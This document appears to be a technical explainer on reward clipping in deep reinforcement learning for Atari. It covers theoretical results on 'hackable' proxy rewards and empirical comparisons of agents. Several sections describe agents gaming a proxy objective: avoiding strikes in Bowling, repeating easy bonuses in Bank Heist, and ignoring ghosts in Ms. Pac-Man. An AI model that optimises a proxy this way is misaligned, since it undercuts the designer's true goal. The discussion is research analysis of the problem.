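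If no reward is negative, a designer who knows the range of the rewards can bound how much return clipping loses. Suppose every non-zero reward lies between 1 and M. The best policy under clipped rewards collects at least as many rewards, after discounting, as the best policy under raw rewards. Its rewards are each worth at least 1, and the other policy's are each worth at most M, so it earns at least 1/M of the highest possible raw return. That is half when M = 2 but only 0.1% when M = 1,000. There is no such guarantee if rewards can be negative, because the clipped agent may accept a huge loss in exchange for two small gains.

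Clipping also makes an agent favor immediate rewards over larger, later ones. An agent with γ = 0.99 that learns from raw rewards would choose a reward of 100 up to 458 steps away over an immediate reward of 1. With clipped rewards, it takes the immediate 1 even if the 100 is only one step further away, because both count as 1.

### A tie

Clipping can also give two policies the same value when one is clearly better under the raw rewards. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) imagine a version of bowling in which an episode is a single throw and the reward is the number of pins that fall. The clipped reward is 1 whether the throw knocks down one pin or all ten, so any policy that is sure to knock down at least one pin is optimal under the clipped rewards.

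An agent trained on raw rewards in this game would learn to aim for a strike. An agent trained on clipped rewards can stop improving once it hits at least one pin on every throw. Its targets for a strike and for a single pin are both 1, so it may learn to aim for either, depending on random error in its estimates.

Clipping can turn a large and a small reward into a tie, and it can reverse the agent's preference if the large reward is less certain. Suppose a risky throw knocks down all ten pins 90% of the time and otherwise misses, while a safe throw always knocks down exactly one. The risky throw has an expected raw reward of 9, compared with 1 for the safe throw. Clipping reduces the ten-pin reward to 1, so the risky throw's expected clipped reward is only 0.9, and the clipped agent prefers the safe throw.

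### Choices that involve chance

If every gain or loss in a single gamble is at least 1, the expected clipped reward is the probability of a gain minus the probability of a loss, regardless of the amounts. The table compares several options, and the agent can take one of them.

| Option | Expected raw reward | Expected clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A sure 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% chance of 1,000, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.01 |
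| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 60% chance of 1, 40% chance of −100 | −39.4 | 0.2 |
| 99% chance of 1, 1% chance of −1,000 | −9.01 | 0.98 |
| 40% chance of 100, 60% chance of −1 | 39.4 | −0.2 |

A 1% chance of a reward of 1,000 has ten times the expected value of a certain reward of 1, but an agent whose rewards are clipped at 1 values it at a hundredth as much. Clipping therefore makes the agent pass up rare large gains, and it will also stop exploring the actions that lead to them once it has learned how rarely they produce a reward.

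Clipping also hides the size of losses. A gamble with a 60% chance of 1 and a 40% chance of −100 loses 39.4 on average, so doing nothing is far better. The clipped agent values the gamble at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and takes it, and would value it the same if the possible loss were a million. The gamble looks better to the agent as the large loss becomes rarer. It values a 99% chance of gaining 1 with a 1% chance of losing 1,000 almost as highly as a sure gain of 1. In the last row, the agent makes the opposite mistake and turns down a very good gamble because it usually loses a little.

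Gambles show the effect of clipping clearly because choosing between them depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied what different kinds of comparison reveal about a reward function. Ranking definite outcomes gives only their order, which is not enough to find the best policy when chance plays a part. Also ranking gambles over whole trajectories determines the rewards that matter, up to positive scaling and a restricted form of shaping. Clipping loses even some of the order, since it makes rewards of 1 and 1,000 equal. A logarithm would keep 1,000 above 1, but it can also misrank gambles.

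### Can clipping create ties without reversals?

In the single throw at bowling, clipping blurs distinctions but reverses no preference. Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that this is impossible if the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random. They call a true reward function and a proxy hackable if there are two policies that one function ranks in one order and the other in the reverse order. Over the set of all policies, any two reward functions either rank all policies alike or are hackable, unless at least one of them gives every policy the same value.

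Clipping can rank the cleaning robot's plans in the wrong order if the robot makes random choices. The true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, and clipping reduces each to 1. Among fixed plans, this creates ties but never reverses the order, because no set of rooms is worth more than a larger set. Now suppose the robot always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom one time in five. This plan is worth 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.3 in true rewards and 1.2 in clipped rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 2 in true rewards but 1 in clipped rewards, so clipping ranks the worse plan higher.

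Better training doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem still holds even if we consider only policies whose proxy return is within some small distance of the best. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies, such as those of an agent that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally tries another at random.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues showed that with a finite list of policies, which includes the case where the agent never randomises, every reward function has some proxy that creates or breaks ties without reversing any preference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this result needs one more condition. The policies' visit counts, meaning the discounted number of times each policy is expected to take each action in each state, must not all lie on a single line. If they do, the expected return under any reward function can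 only rise, fall or stay constant along that line, so two reward functions whose returns both vary must rank the policies in either the same order or exactly the reverse order. Even with this condition, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and the clipped reward may not be one.

These results don't show how much score an agent loses. The original and clipped rewards count as a hackable pair if clipping reverses even one preference between two policies, even if the policies differ little in value and the agent is unlikely to find either. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict for this reason, and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause trouble in practice. The theorems rule out a general proof that clipping is safe, so the designer has to examine the particular task.

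### Information that no learning algorithm can recover

Castro describes the effect of clipping as aliasing, which means that different things produce the same reading, and concludes that clipping makes rewards partially observable. In a partially observable problem, the agent sees only part of what determines the outcome, like a card player who can't see the other hands.

Clipping can hide which of the two paths in the earlier example is better. Two games could be identical except for the reward on step 4 of the second path, which is 3 in one game and 100 in the other. The five small rewards are worth more in the first game (4.90 to 2.88), but the large reward is worth more in the second (96.1 to 4.90). The clipped rewards are the same in both games, so an algorithm that learns only from them must treat the games alike. It will be wrong in one of them, however long it trains and however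 large its network is.

Memory often helps agents cope with partial observability, but it doesn't help here, because a long record of clipped rewards contains no more information about their original sizes than a single one does. The screen may show differences in reward size, for example through the score display or the number of pins left standing, and the network may learn to recognise them. But recognising a strike doesn't help an agent whose learning targets assign the same value to a strike and a single pin.

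## How did agents trained on clipped rewards play?

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared two Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games, one trained on clipped rewards and the other on raw rewards with Pop-Art. Neither was clearly better overall, but their scores differed greatly in many games, and they played some games in visibly different ways. Other researchers later found that an agent trained on clipped rewards in Bowling had learned to avoid the best throws. Researchers still train agents on clipped rewards and report raw scores, as *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) does.

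### The comparison on 57 games

Each agent trained for 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at normal speed. The researchers then took the best-performing agent in each game and had it play 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes each. They converted the results to human-normalised scores, where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

The agent trained on raw rewards with Pop-Art, called the unclipped agent below, scored higher than the clipped agent in 31 of the 57 games and lower in 25. They tied in Montezuma's Revenge, where both scored 0. The median difference in human-normalised score was 0.4% and the mean difference was 34%, both in the unclipped agent's favour.

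Neither average is a good summary. The median game is Pitfall, in which the clipped agent scored −29.9, the unclipped agent −2.6 and the human 6,464. Neither agent learned to play it, so the small median difference doesn't show that clipping had little effect in a typical game.

The mean difference between the unclipped and clipped agents depends on a few extreme results. Gopher alone adds 34 percentage points. Video Pinball has an even larger effect, because random play scores 16,257 and the human 17,668, so a gap of 1,411 points counts as 100%. The unclipped agent scored about 254,000 points less than the clipped one, a loss of almost 18,000%. With that loss included, the raw scores give a mean difference of about −260%. The published mean of +34% appears to be calculated with a random-play score of 0 for Video Pinball.

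| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | Unclipped, with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

The unclipped agent scored less than random play in Star Gunner, Wizard of Wor and Chopper Command. An agent that had learned to maximise raw rewards should easily beat random play, so these low scores are probably due to failed training rather than a bad objective.

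In *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, Dann and Thangarajah (2021) tested Spectral DQN, which learns from raw rewards by splitting each one into several small parts that add up to the original. It clearly outperformed Pop-Art in Chopper Command and Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, a player can build up a bonus multiplier, so rewards tend to grow until the player loses the ball. Dann and Thangarajah argue that large late rewards can then dominate training and disrupt what the agent has learned about the early part of the game. Some of the clipped agent's lead in these two games may therefore be due to a weakness of Pop-Art.

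### Ghosts, motherships and lost lives

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze and can also eat the ghosts for a short time after eating a power pellet. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the value of an ordinary pellet as 25 points, while other accounts of the game give 10. A ghost worth 1,600 points is worth as much as 64 or 160 pellets, depending on the figure used, but clipping makes its reward equal to that of a single pellet.

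An agent trained on clipped rewards gains no extra reward by leaving a nearby pellet to chase a ghost, which moves and soon becomes dangerous again. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that their agent trained with clipping valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the agent trained without it learned to hunt ghosts and scored 83% more.

A better learning algorithm can still make up for the score lost to clipping. In the results that Pohlen and colleagues collected, Rainbow scored 5,380 in Ms. Pac-Man with clipped rewards, more than the 4,964 that Double DQN scored with unclipped rewards.

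The result was the opposite in Time Pilot, where the player flies a plane, shoots down enemy aircraft, and can destroy a mothership to reach the next level. The unclipped agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earned many points. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. It scored 8,339 points, against 4,870 for the unclipped agent. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe the clipped agent's strategy as safer and more homogeneous, and say that it earns more in the long run.

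Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the unclipped agent did worse partly because both agents were short-sighted. With γ = 0.99, the agents considered only rewards within the next dozen or so seconds, though a game can last 30 minutes. An agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 15 decisions a second, so a reward 12 seconds away has a weight of 0.16 and a reward a minute away has a weight of about 0.0001. The unclipped agent compared the points for different targets correctly, but it gave almost no weight to how its choices would affect the rest of the game.

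The clipped agent did especially badly in Centipede, where it scored about a ninth as much as the unclipped agent. A remark by Dann and Thangarajah suggests a possible reason. When the player loses a life, the game gives a series of small rewards. Clipping would make each of these worth as much as the largest reward in the game, so losing a life could look attractive. But DQN treats a lost life as the end of a training episode, which may keep the agent from connecting these rewards with losing the life. Van Hasselt and colleagues do not describe how the clipped agent played Centipede, so this explanation is uncertain.

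### What else differed between the two agents

The unclipped agent also used Pop-Art and had no error clipping, and either of these differences could have affected how well it played.

Error clipping gives too little weight to rare outcomes, so it can make an agent take too many risks even if its rewards stay clipped. Suppose an action usually leads to a future worth 10, but 5% of the time it ends the game with no further reward. The action's average value is 9.5, but with error clipping the estimate settles at about 9.95, so the risk lowers the estimate by only 0.05 instead of 0.5. Removing error clipping would correct this and could raise the score in a game where survival matters.

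Pop-Art might also have helped an agent with clipped rewards, since it adjusts to how often rewards occur as well as how large they are. One reviewer asked whether Pop-Art would work better with clipping and called this an important experiment. Van Hasselt and colleagues did not report that experiment. Their table of scores also leaves out the agent that learned from raw rewards without Pop-Art.

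Van Hasselt and colleagues took the scores for the agent trained on clipped rewards from an earlier paper and ran new experiments only for the Pop-Art agent. They used the same evaluation procedure as the earlier paper, but they also roughly tuned the Pop-Art agent's learning rate. Small differences between the two sets of scores are therefore weak evidence about the effect of clipping.

The agents' behaviour in Ms. Pac-Man is better evidence of the effect of reward clipping than their scores are. Pop-Art or the removal of error clipping could make an agent better at maximising its reward, but only the raw rewards give it a reason to prefer ghosts to pellets, because reward clipping makes the two worth the same.

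### Agents that repeat small rewards

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, compared agents' scores with human world records instead of an ordinary tester's scores. They trained Rainbow-IQN, an improved version of Rainbow, with clipped rewards. In the median game, the agent got 3.1% of the way from random play to the world record. They named reward clipping as one possible reason, along with poor exploration, a lack of human background knowledge and getting stuck in repetitive strategies.

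In Bank Heist, for instance, the agent learned that bonuses reappear when it changes level, and it collected the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

Clipping could encourage such loops, because a small reward that is easy to repeat counts as much as a large one that is hard to reach. But when van Hasselt and colleagues removed clipping, Double DQN's scores in most of these games hardly changed. They went from 1,031 to 1,103 in Bank Heist, from 12,992 to 13,150 in Kangaroo and from 218 to 184 in Tutankham. The score in Krull rose more, from 7,921 to 9,745. Removing clipping still left the agent far below the world record of 82,058 in Bank Heist.

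Toromanoff and colleagues suggest that clipping may also make exploration harder. In Kangaroo, their agent collected rewards on the first level but never tried to reach the next. Reaching a new level may bring a larger reward, but clipping would make it equal to the smaller ones. However, an agent that never reaches the next level would not receive the larger reward even without clipping, so clipping cannot be the whole explanation.

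### Why would an agent avoid strikes?

Bowling is the clearest case of an agent trained on clipped rewards lowering its own score. Toromanoff and colleagues report that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. This goes further than the single-throw example, where clipping made a strike worth the same as hitting one pin.

A game has ten turns, called frames, with up to two throws in each. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Atari environment, defines a strike in its documentation as knocking down all ten pins with the first throw, and a spare as taking both throws to do so. In standard scoring, a spare also earns the number of pins that fall on the next throw, and a strike earns the pins from the next two. The full value of either therefore isn't known until after those throws.

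In Bowling, the number of clipped rewards the agent receives depends on when the game awards points. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, describe the game as awarding points at the end of each turn, not after each throw. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, add that if all the pins fall, the points arrive with the next turn's points at the end of that turn, so the agent receives one reward instead of two. Toromanoff and colleagues say that ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300. These accounts are consistent if the game holds back points until a turn ends with at least one pin standing.

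Under that rule, an agent that leaves a pin standing in every turn receives ten clipped rewards, and it receives one fewer for each strike or spare before the last turn. The table does not include discounting.

| How the agent plays | Throws | Score | Clipped rewards | Clipped rewards per throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pin in every turn | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Nine pins in every turn | 20 | 90 | 10 | 0.50 |
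| A strike and a nine-pin turn, alternating | 15 | 140 | 5 | 0.33 |
| All strikes, with two bonus throws | 12 | 300 | 1 | 0.08 |

With clipped rewards, the perfect game ranks last, and hitting nine pins earns no more than hitting one. An agent trained on these rewards should learn to hit at least one pin in every turn but never all ten.

Toromanoff and colleagues describe the best clipped strategy as knocking down pins one by one, which suggests they thought the game gave a reward after each throw. If it did, leaving a pin standing after the first throw could bring two clipped rewards in a turn instead of one, and the agent would have even more reason to avoid strikes. The agent gets more clipped reward by avoiding strikes under either scoring rule.

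Sources also disagree about the highest possible score. *Deep TAMER* (2017) gives 270, on the grounds that the Atari game has no extra throws after the tenth turn. Atari Archive, a website about the history of Atari games, describes bonus throws and a maximum of 300. Toromanoff and colleagues list a world record of 300, which supports the higher figure. Clipping reduces a reward of 270 or 300 to 1, so the disagreement doesn't affect the argument.

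### What the Bowling scores show

The scores that Pohlen and colleagues collected fit this account. The agent Ape-X DQN learns from many copies of a game in parallel. Ape-X DQfD builds on it by also learning from recordings of an expert human player.

| Player | Rewards in training | Bowling score |
|---|---|---|
| Ape-X DQN | Clipped | 17.6 |
| Rainbow | Clipped | 30.0 |
| Random play | None | 35.2 |
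| Average human | None | 161.0 |
| Ape-X DQfD | Raw | 216.3 |

In Bowling, two strong agents scored less than random play. They may still have learned, because an agent that hits one pin in every turn gets the maximum number of clipped rewards with a score of only 10. Random play can score more because it gets some strikes and spares by accident and has not learned to avoid them. The comparison is uncertain, though, because Van Hasselt and colleagues list a random score of 23.1, which would put Rainbow slightly above random play.

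More training did not help either. Rainbow-IQN scored 29.4 after 10 million frames, 30.0 after 50 million and 29.9 after 200 million, an average of about three pins per turn. If the agent was already scoring in every turn, it was receiving the maximum clipped reward, so further training would not have rewarded better aim.

The clipped Double DQN in the 57-game comparison scored 68.1 in Bowling, or almost seven pins per turn, so clipping doesn't force an agent to score 30. Clipping gives the same reward for three pins as for seven, so which of these an agent learns may depend on details of the algorithm or on chance.

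### Other explanations for the Bowling scores

Ape-X DQfD scored more than seven times as much as Rainbow, but it had two advantages besides raw rewards. It learned from expert recordings, and its discount factor was 0.999 instead of the usual 0.99.

The recordings probably helped the agent discover good throws, but imitation alone can't explain its average score of 216.3, because the expert's best game reached only 149 points. To go beyond the expert, the agent needed rewards that distinguished better throws from worse ones. Pohlen and colleagues tested the agent without the recordings in six games, but Bowling was not one of them, so it is unknown how much the recordings helped there.

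The higher discount factor could also have helped, because the points for a spare arrive late. Dann and Thangarajah estimate that the game awards points about 100 frames after a throw, but takes about 100 frames longer after a spare. At four frames per decision, the extra wait is 25 decisions. Suppose the agent can either knock down nine pins in a turn for 9 points, or bowl a spare and then hit nine pins on the next throw, which makes the spare worth 19. With γ = 0.99, the extra wait reduces the 19 points to 14.8, so the spare is still better. It would be worth 11.5 even if the wait were twice as long. With γ = 0.96, the 25-decision wait reduces the 19 points to 6.8, and the agent would do better to knock down nine pins every time.

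The usual discount factor of 0.99 is therefore high enough for an agent with raw rewards to prefer spares in this example. A longer horizon would strengthen that preference, but it would not make an agent with clipped rewards prefer spares. Even without discounting, that agent would receive one clipped reward for a perfect game and ten for a game of single pins.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained an agent without discounting, and it also outscored Rainbow and Ape-X DQN in Bowling. Their method, RUDDER, predicts the final return from the whole course of play and gives immediate credit to the actions that change the prediction. They did not clip rewards either, but divided them all by a common factor so that the agent could recognise the advantage of large delayed rewards.

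The results show that clipping is not the only difficulty in Bowling, since RUDDER scored considerably higher than a PPO agent that received the same unclipped rewards and also had no discounting. Even when a strike earns more reward than a single pin, an agent can still have trouble learning which earlier movement produced it.

The two versions of Double DQN are more closely matched than Rainbow and Ape-X DQfD, because neither version had expert recordings and both used γ = 0.99. The score rose from 68.1 with clipping to 102.1 without it, or from 33% to 57% on the human-normalised scale. This suggests that raw rewards help, although Pop-Art and the removal of error clipping may also have contributed. The unclipped Double DQN still scored more than 100 points below Ape-X DQfD, a gap that clipping cannot explain.

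An agent trained on clipped rewards can still play Bowling well if it gets the missing information elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues showed a person recordings of their agent's play and asked which actions and situations were good or bad. They trained a network to predict these judgements and gave the agent extra rewards based on the predictions. The agent scored about 180, compared with about 150 for a human expert, although the game's own rewards remained clipped. With the human feedback, the agent could be rewarded for a good throw before the game had awarded any points for it.

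## Why does clipping often raise the true score anyway?

Clipping helps mainly because it keeps rewards small, and an agent with settings suited to small rewards learns badly from large ones. Rescaling the rewards gives most of the same benefit without discarding their relative sizes. In some experiments, however, agents trained on clipped rewards scored higher than agents trained on rescaled ones. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this advantage, but the evidence for each is indirect.

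### Clipping, Pop-Art and raw rewards compared

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared three versions of an actor-critic agent on 57 Atari games, with eight training runs per game. One version learned from clipped rewards, one used Pop-Art, and one learned from raw rewards with no rescaling. All three learned their own discount factor and how long to repeat each action.

The version with raw rewards did very badly, even though it used RMSProp and gradient clipping, which both limit the effect of large rewards. Pop-Art did much better, but reward clipping still had a significantly higher median human-normalised score. Of the four standard Atari shortcuts compared with adaptive methods, reward clipping was the only one that clearly beat its replacement.

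Pop-Art still scored much higher in several games. In Centipede, for example, the clipped agent got stuck with a poor policy. A median over 57 games hides such differences, which is one reason Castro recommends analysing results game by game.

The learning rate may also have favoured clipping. The researchers tuned it on an early version of the agent that had none of the adaptive methods and so probably learned from clipped rewards. They then used the same rate for Pop-Art.

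### How much of the benefit comes from reward scale?

*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* tested PPO on the same 57 games, with three training runs per game. PPO did much worse without clipping. Adding several techniques from DreamerV3, an agent designed to handle many tasks with the same settings, recovered most of the lost performance, though PPO with clipping alone still did slightly better. When clipping was on, the techniques made little difference.

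Symlog, which compresses large value targets logarithmically, was by far the most useful technique. It greatly improved PPO without reward clipping but slightly harmed PPO with it. This suggests that clipping helps PPO mainly by keeping the value targets small.

PPO probably fails on large rewards because its value estimates move too slowly toward their targets. PPO already rescales the advantages it uses to update the policy, but this version did not rescale the value targets. It also clipped the value loss with a limit of 0.1, so once a state's estimate has moved 0.1 toward its target in a round of updates, that state's loss stops moving it. At that rate, an estimate would need 10,000 rounds to get from 0 to 1,000, which is more rounds than the whole training run had. With clipped rewards, an estimate that should be 10 needs only about 100 rounds. Updates for similar states can move an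 estimate further, so the 0.1 limit slows its movement but does not strictly cap it.

Clipping may hardly matter if other parts of the training already keep it stable. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems, using rewards that a second model learned from expert solutions. The researchers tried no clipping and five clipping ranges, the narrowest from 0 to 2 and the widest from −10 to 10. With clipping, the model solved 52% to 58% of test problems on its first attempt, with no clear trend as the range widened. Without clipping, it solved 58%, the same as with the best range.

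### Does a higher count usually mean a higher score?

Reward scale cannot explain why clipping beat Pop-Art, because Pop-Art also corrects the scale. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that collecting rewards frequently is a very good strategy in many Atari games.

This explains why clipping often does little harm, but not why it would help. If the count and the score ranked all policies in the same order, an agent that learned perfectly would do equally well with either. Clipping can therefore raise the score only if the count is also easier to learn from.

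### Are clipped returns less noisy?

Clipping can make it easier to tell which policy is better, because a few large rewards no longer dominate the return. Suppose an agent collects about 100 rewards per episode, with a standard deviation of 10. Each reward has a 99% chance of being worth 10 points and a 1% chance of being worth 1,600.

| | Average return | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the average |
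|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 2,590 | about 1,600 | 62% |
| Clipped rewards | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The agent needs about 38 times as many episodes to estimate its average raw return as it needs to estimate its average clipped return with the same relative accuracy. Pop-Art doesn't change this, because dividing every return by 1,600 shrinks the average and the noise equally. If a new policy collects 10% more rewards of both kinds, the clipped agent can therefore detect the improvement much sooner. But if the new policy only replaces small rewards with 1,600-point ones, the clipped agent will never detect the improvement.

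Some evidence suggests that less noisy returns help actor-critic agents. In *DNA*, Aitchison and Sweetser (2022) introduced a version of PPO with separate policy and value networks. They estimated that the noise in the policy's updates was about 220 times as large as the true gradient, compared with 17.5 times for the value updates. They therefore estimated the policy's advantages by relying less on the actual rewards and more on the network's predictions, which reduces noise but adds bias. Undoing this change lowered the agent's overall score on five test games from 252 to 191. Clipping makes a similar trade, but Aitchison and Sweetser did not measure how it affects the noise.

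Clipping has a more direct use when the rewards contain errors. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied agents whose rewards came from a second network that was still learning, so some of the rewards were wrong. It tested clipping with two reward formulas on three tasks. With a linear formula, clipping helped an agent learn about 23 more skills in one task, raised accuracy by 1 to 1.5 percentage points in another, and made almost no difference in the third. With a logarithmic formula, it lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points in one task. Atari rewards are exact changes in the score, so they have no such errors for clipping to remove.

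### Does clipping improve exploration?

Clipping may encourage an agent to keep exploring by giving small rewards more influence on learning. After Pop-Art adapts to rewards of 1,600, a reward of 10 has little effect on the policy. A clipped agent learns as much from a reward of 10 as from one of 1,600, so it can learn from more of its successes early in training.

Rescaling can also harm exploration when rewards are rare. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, DreamerV3's designers argue that if an agent has found almost no rewards, the standard deviation of its returns is tiny, so dividing returns by it magnifies noise and the policy may settle on some actions too early. The version of Pop-Art in the 2019 comparison could magnify returns by up to 10,000 times, whereas clipping never magnifies a whole-number reward.

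DreamerV3 avoids the problem by dividing returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, and only when that range is greater than 1. Adding this scaling to PPO without reward clipping helped only slightly, but PPO still normalised its advantages in the usual way, so the experiment is a weak test of the argument.

Clipping can also make exploration worse, since it hides the larger reward for reaching a new level. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) describes a much stronger successor to Rainbow that trains on clipped rewards. The agent still scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are hard to find, and the researchers attribute this to the lack of a dedicated exploration method.

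### Can clipping make up for a short planning horizon?

A low discount factor makes an agent undervalue survival, and clipping can partly correct this by making risky large rewards less attractive. Suppose an agent earns 10 points at every tenth decision and has 3,000 decisions left, so playing safely will bring another 3,000 points. It can instead try for a 500-point bonus, with a 50% chance of getting the bonus and continuing as before, and a 50% chance of ending the game with no further points.

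| How the agent values rewards | Play safely | Try for the bonus | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score, no discounting | 3,000 | 1,750 | Safe |
| Raw rewards, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 300 | Bonus |
| Clipped rewards, γ = 0.99 | 10 | 5.5 | Safe |
| Raw rewards, γ = 0.999 | 950 | 725 | Safe |

With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the 3,000 points the agent would give up by losing to about 100, so it risks losing to get the bonus. Clipping cuts the bonus to 1, and the agent correctly refuses the risk, but it would also refuse if the bonus were large enough to justify it. Raising γ to 0.999 also corrects the choice and leaves the size of the bonus unchanged. This resembles Time Pilot, where the clipped agent ignored the valuable mothership and scored more.

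If this were the main reason clipping helps, the advantage of clipping should shrink as the discount factor rises. Some evidence fits this prediction, since clipping did slightly better than the DreamerV3 techniques in PPO with γ = 0.99, while Aitchison and Sweetser found no advantage over rescaling with γ = 0.999.

A short horizon explains the 2019 comparison less well. The agents in that comparison learned their own discount factors, and in some games the Pop-Art agent's horizon grew to about 1,000 decisions, yet clipping kept its overall lead. In other games the learned horizon became shorter, so a short horizon may still explain part of the lead.

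### Does the benefit depend on the algorithm?

Aitchison and Sweetser worried that clipping the game's rewards would make the agent pursue the wrong objective, so they instead rescaled rewards so that returns had a variance of 1. They write that clipping gave no advantage over rescaling for either PPO or DNA, but they report no scores for the comparison. They did limit the rescaled rewards to between −5 and 5, though this limit very rarely had any effect.

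An agent can play well without ordinary reward clipping. Under settings similar to Rainbow's, PPO without it reached a median human-normalised score of 224% on 57 games, against 223% for Rainbow with clipped rewards. DNA reached 311%. These figures come from one training run per game.

*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* reports poor results for unclipped PPO, but its comparison removed clipping without rescaling the rewards. Aitchison and Sweetser replaced clipping with rescaling, so the two findings do not conflict. PPO needs some way to control reward scale, but it does not have to be clipping.

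Aitchison and Sweetser suggest that Q-learning agents may need clipping more than PPO does, because their returns vary so much. The comparison by van Hasselt and colleagues gives little support for this, since Double DQN, a Q-learning agent, did about as well overall with Pop-Art as with clipping. Clipping had its clearest advantage over rescaling with an actor-critic in the 2019 comparison. That advantage doesn't apply to actor-critics in general, since PPO is also an actor-critic.

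Tuning may matter more than the type of algorithm. Aitchison and Sweetser tuned their agents with rescaled rewards and found no benefit from clipping. The 2019 comparison probably used a learning rate chosen with clipping on, and clipping scored higher. However, the PPO study also searched for better settings for the DreamerV3 techniques and found no improvement, so tuning may not explain every result.

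### Which recent Atari agents still clip?

Many recent agents, including Beyond the Rainbow and the 2026 agent Optimistic Policy Regularization, still train on clipped rewards. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduced PQN, a fast form of Q-learning that needs no stored memory of past steps. PQN uses the Atari settings from CleanRL, which clips rewards by default. The researchers chose these settings to match their main baseline and to compare PQN with Rainbow's published scores.

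Beyond the Rainbow's design also depends on small rewards. It subtracts up to 0.9 from the reward when the agent takes an action that is unlikely under its policy. This penalty is significant relative to a clipped reward of 1 but negligible relative to a raw reward of 1,600. Without the method that includes the penalty, the agent's score in the game Phoenix fell from about 330,000 to 184,000. Removing clipping would therefore probably require retuning the penalty. The same agent uses unclipped rewards in Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels.

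Beyond the Rainbow plays most Atari games very well despite clipping its rewards. It scored 13,200 in Ms. Pac-Man, almost twice the human score. Bowling is an exception. The table compares Beyond the Rainbow with two agents that Aitchison and Sweetser trained on rescaled rewards. All three trained for 200 million frames in games that sometimes repeated the previous action at random.

| Player | Rewards in training | Bowling | Centipede | Chopper Command |
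|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | None | 161 | 12,017 | 7,388 |
| PPO | Rescaled | 175 | 53,676 | 18,160 |
| DNA | Rescaled | 187 | 49,444 | 26,998 |
| Beyond the Rainbow | Clipped | 63 | 64,242 | 956,870 |

The table suggests that the effect of clipping varies by game, although the agents differ in many ways besides their rewards. In Centipede, a better algorithm overcame the problem that had limited earlier clipped agents. In Bowling, Beyond the Rainbow scored far less than PPO and DNA, although it was much stronger in Chopper Command. PQN scored only 28.7 in Bowling after 400 million frames.

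### When an easier objective gives a better result

An agent can lose points because it is trained on the wrong objective or because it fails to learn the best policy for that objective. Clipping can increase the first loss while reducing the second. Suppose the highest possible score in a game is 1,000, and the best policy for clipped rewards would score 800. If an agent reaches 700 when trained on clipped rewards and 500 when trained on raw rewards, clipping is the better choice. With clipping, the agent loses 200 points to the wrong objective and 100 to imperfect learning, whereas with raw rewards it loses 500 to imperfect learning.

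Discounting can help in the same way. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also tested an agent that maximised the undiscounted return, which is closer to the score researchers report. The agent did very badly overall, but it outscored both Rainbow and Ape-X in Bowling.

An easier objective helps only if learning it also teaches the agent to do well at the real task. If an agent received a reward of 1 at every step of a fixed-length game, every policy would be optimal, and the agent would learn nothing about how to score. Better algorithms can reduce the 100 points lost through imperfect learning in the example above, but an agent that learned the clipped objective perfectly would still score only 800.

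## How can an agent learn from raw rewards of very different sizes?

Clipping keeps learning updates small by discarding the sizes of rewards. Later methods keep updates small while learning from the raw rewards. Some rescale the numbers the network has to predict, some compress them, and some split each reward into parts. Compressing the rewards themselves changes the objective. Changing the units of the network's predictions can leave the objective unchanged, but only if the method handles averages correctly.

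### Pop-Art

The name Pop-Art is short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". For the rescaling, the program keeps a running mean μ of the learning targets and a running mean ν of their squares. When a new target Y arrives, it updates both:

new μ = (1 − β)μ + βY

new ν = (1 − β)ν + βY²

The step size β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly these statistics change. The scale σ is the standard deviation of the targets, √(ν − μ²). The network learns to predict the normalised target (Y − μ)/σ, which is usually around 1 in size whatever the game's scoring. To get a value in points, the program multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ.

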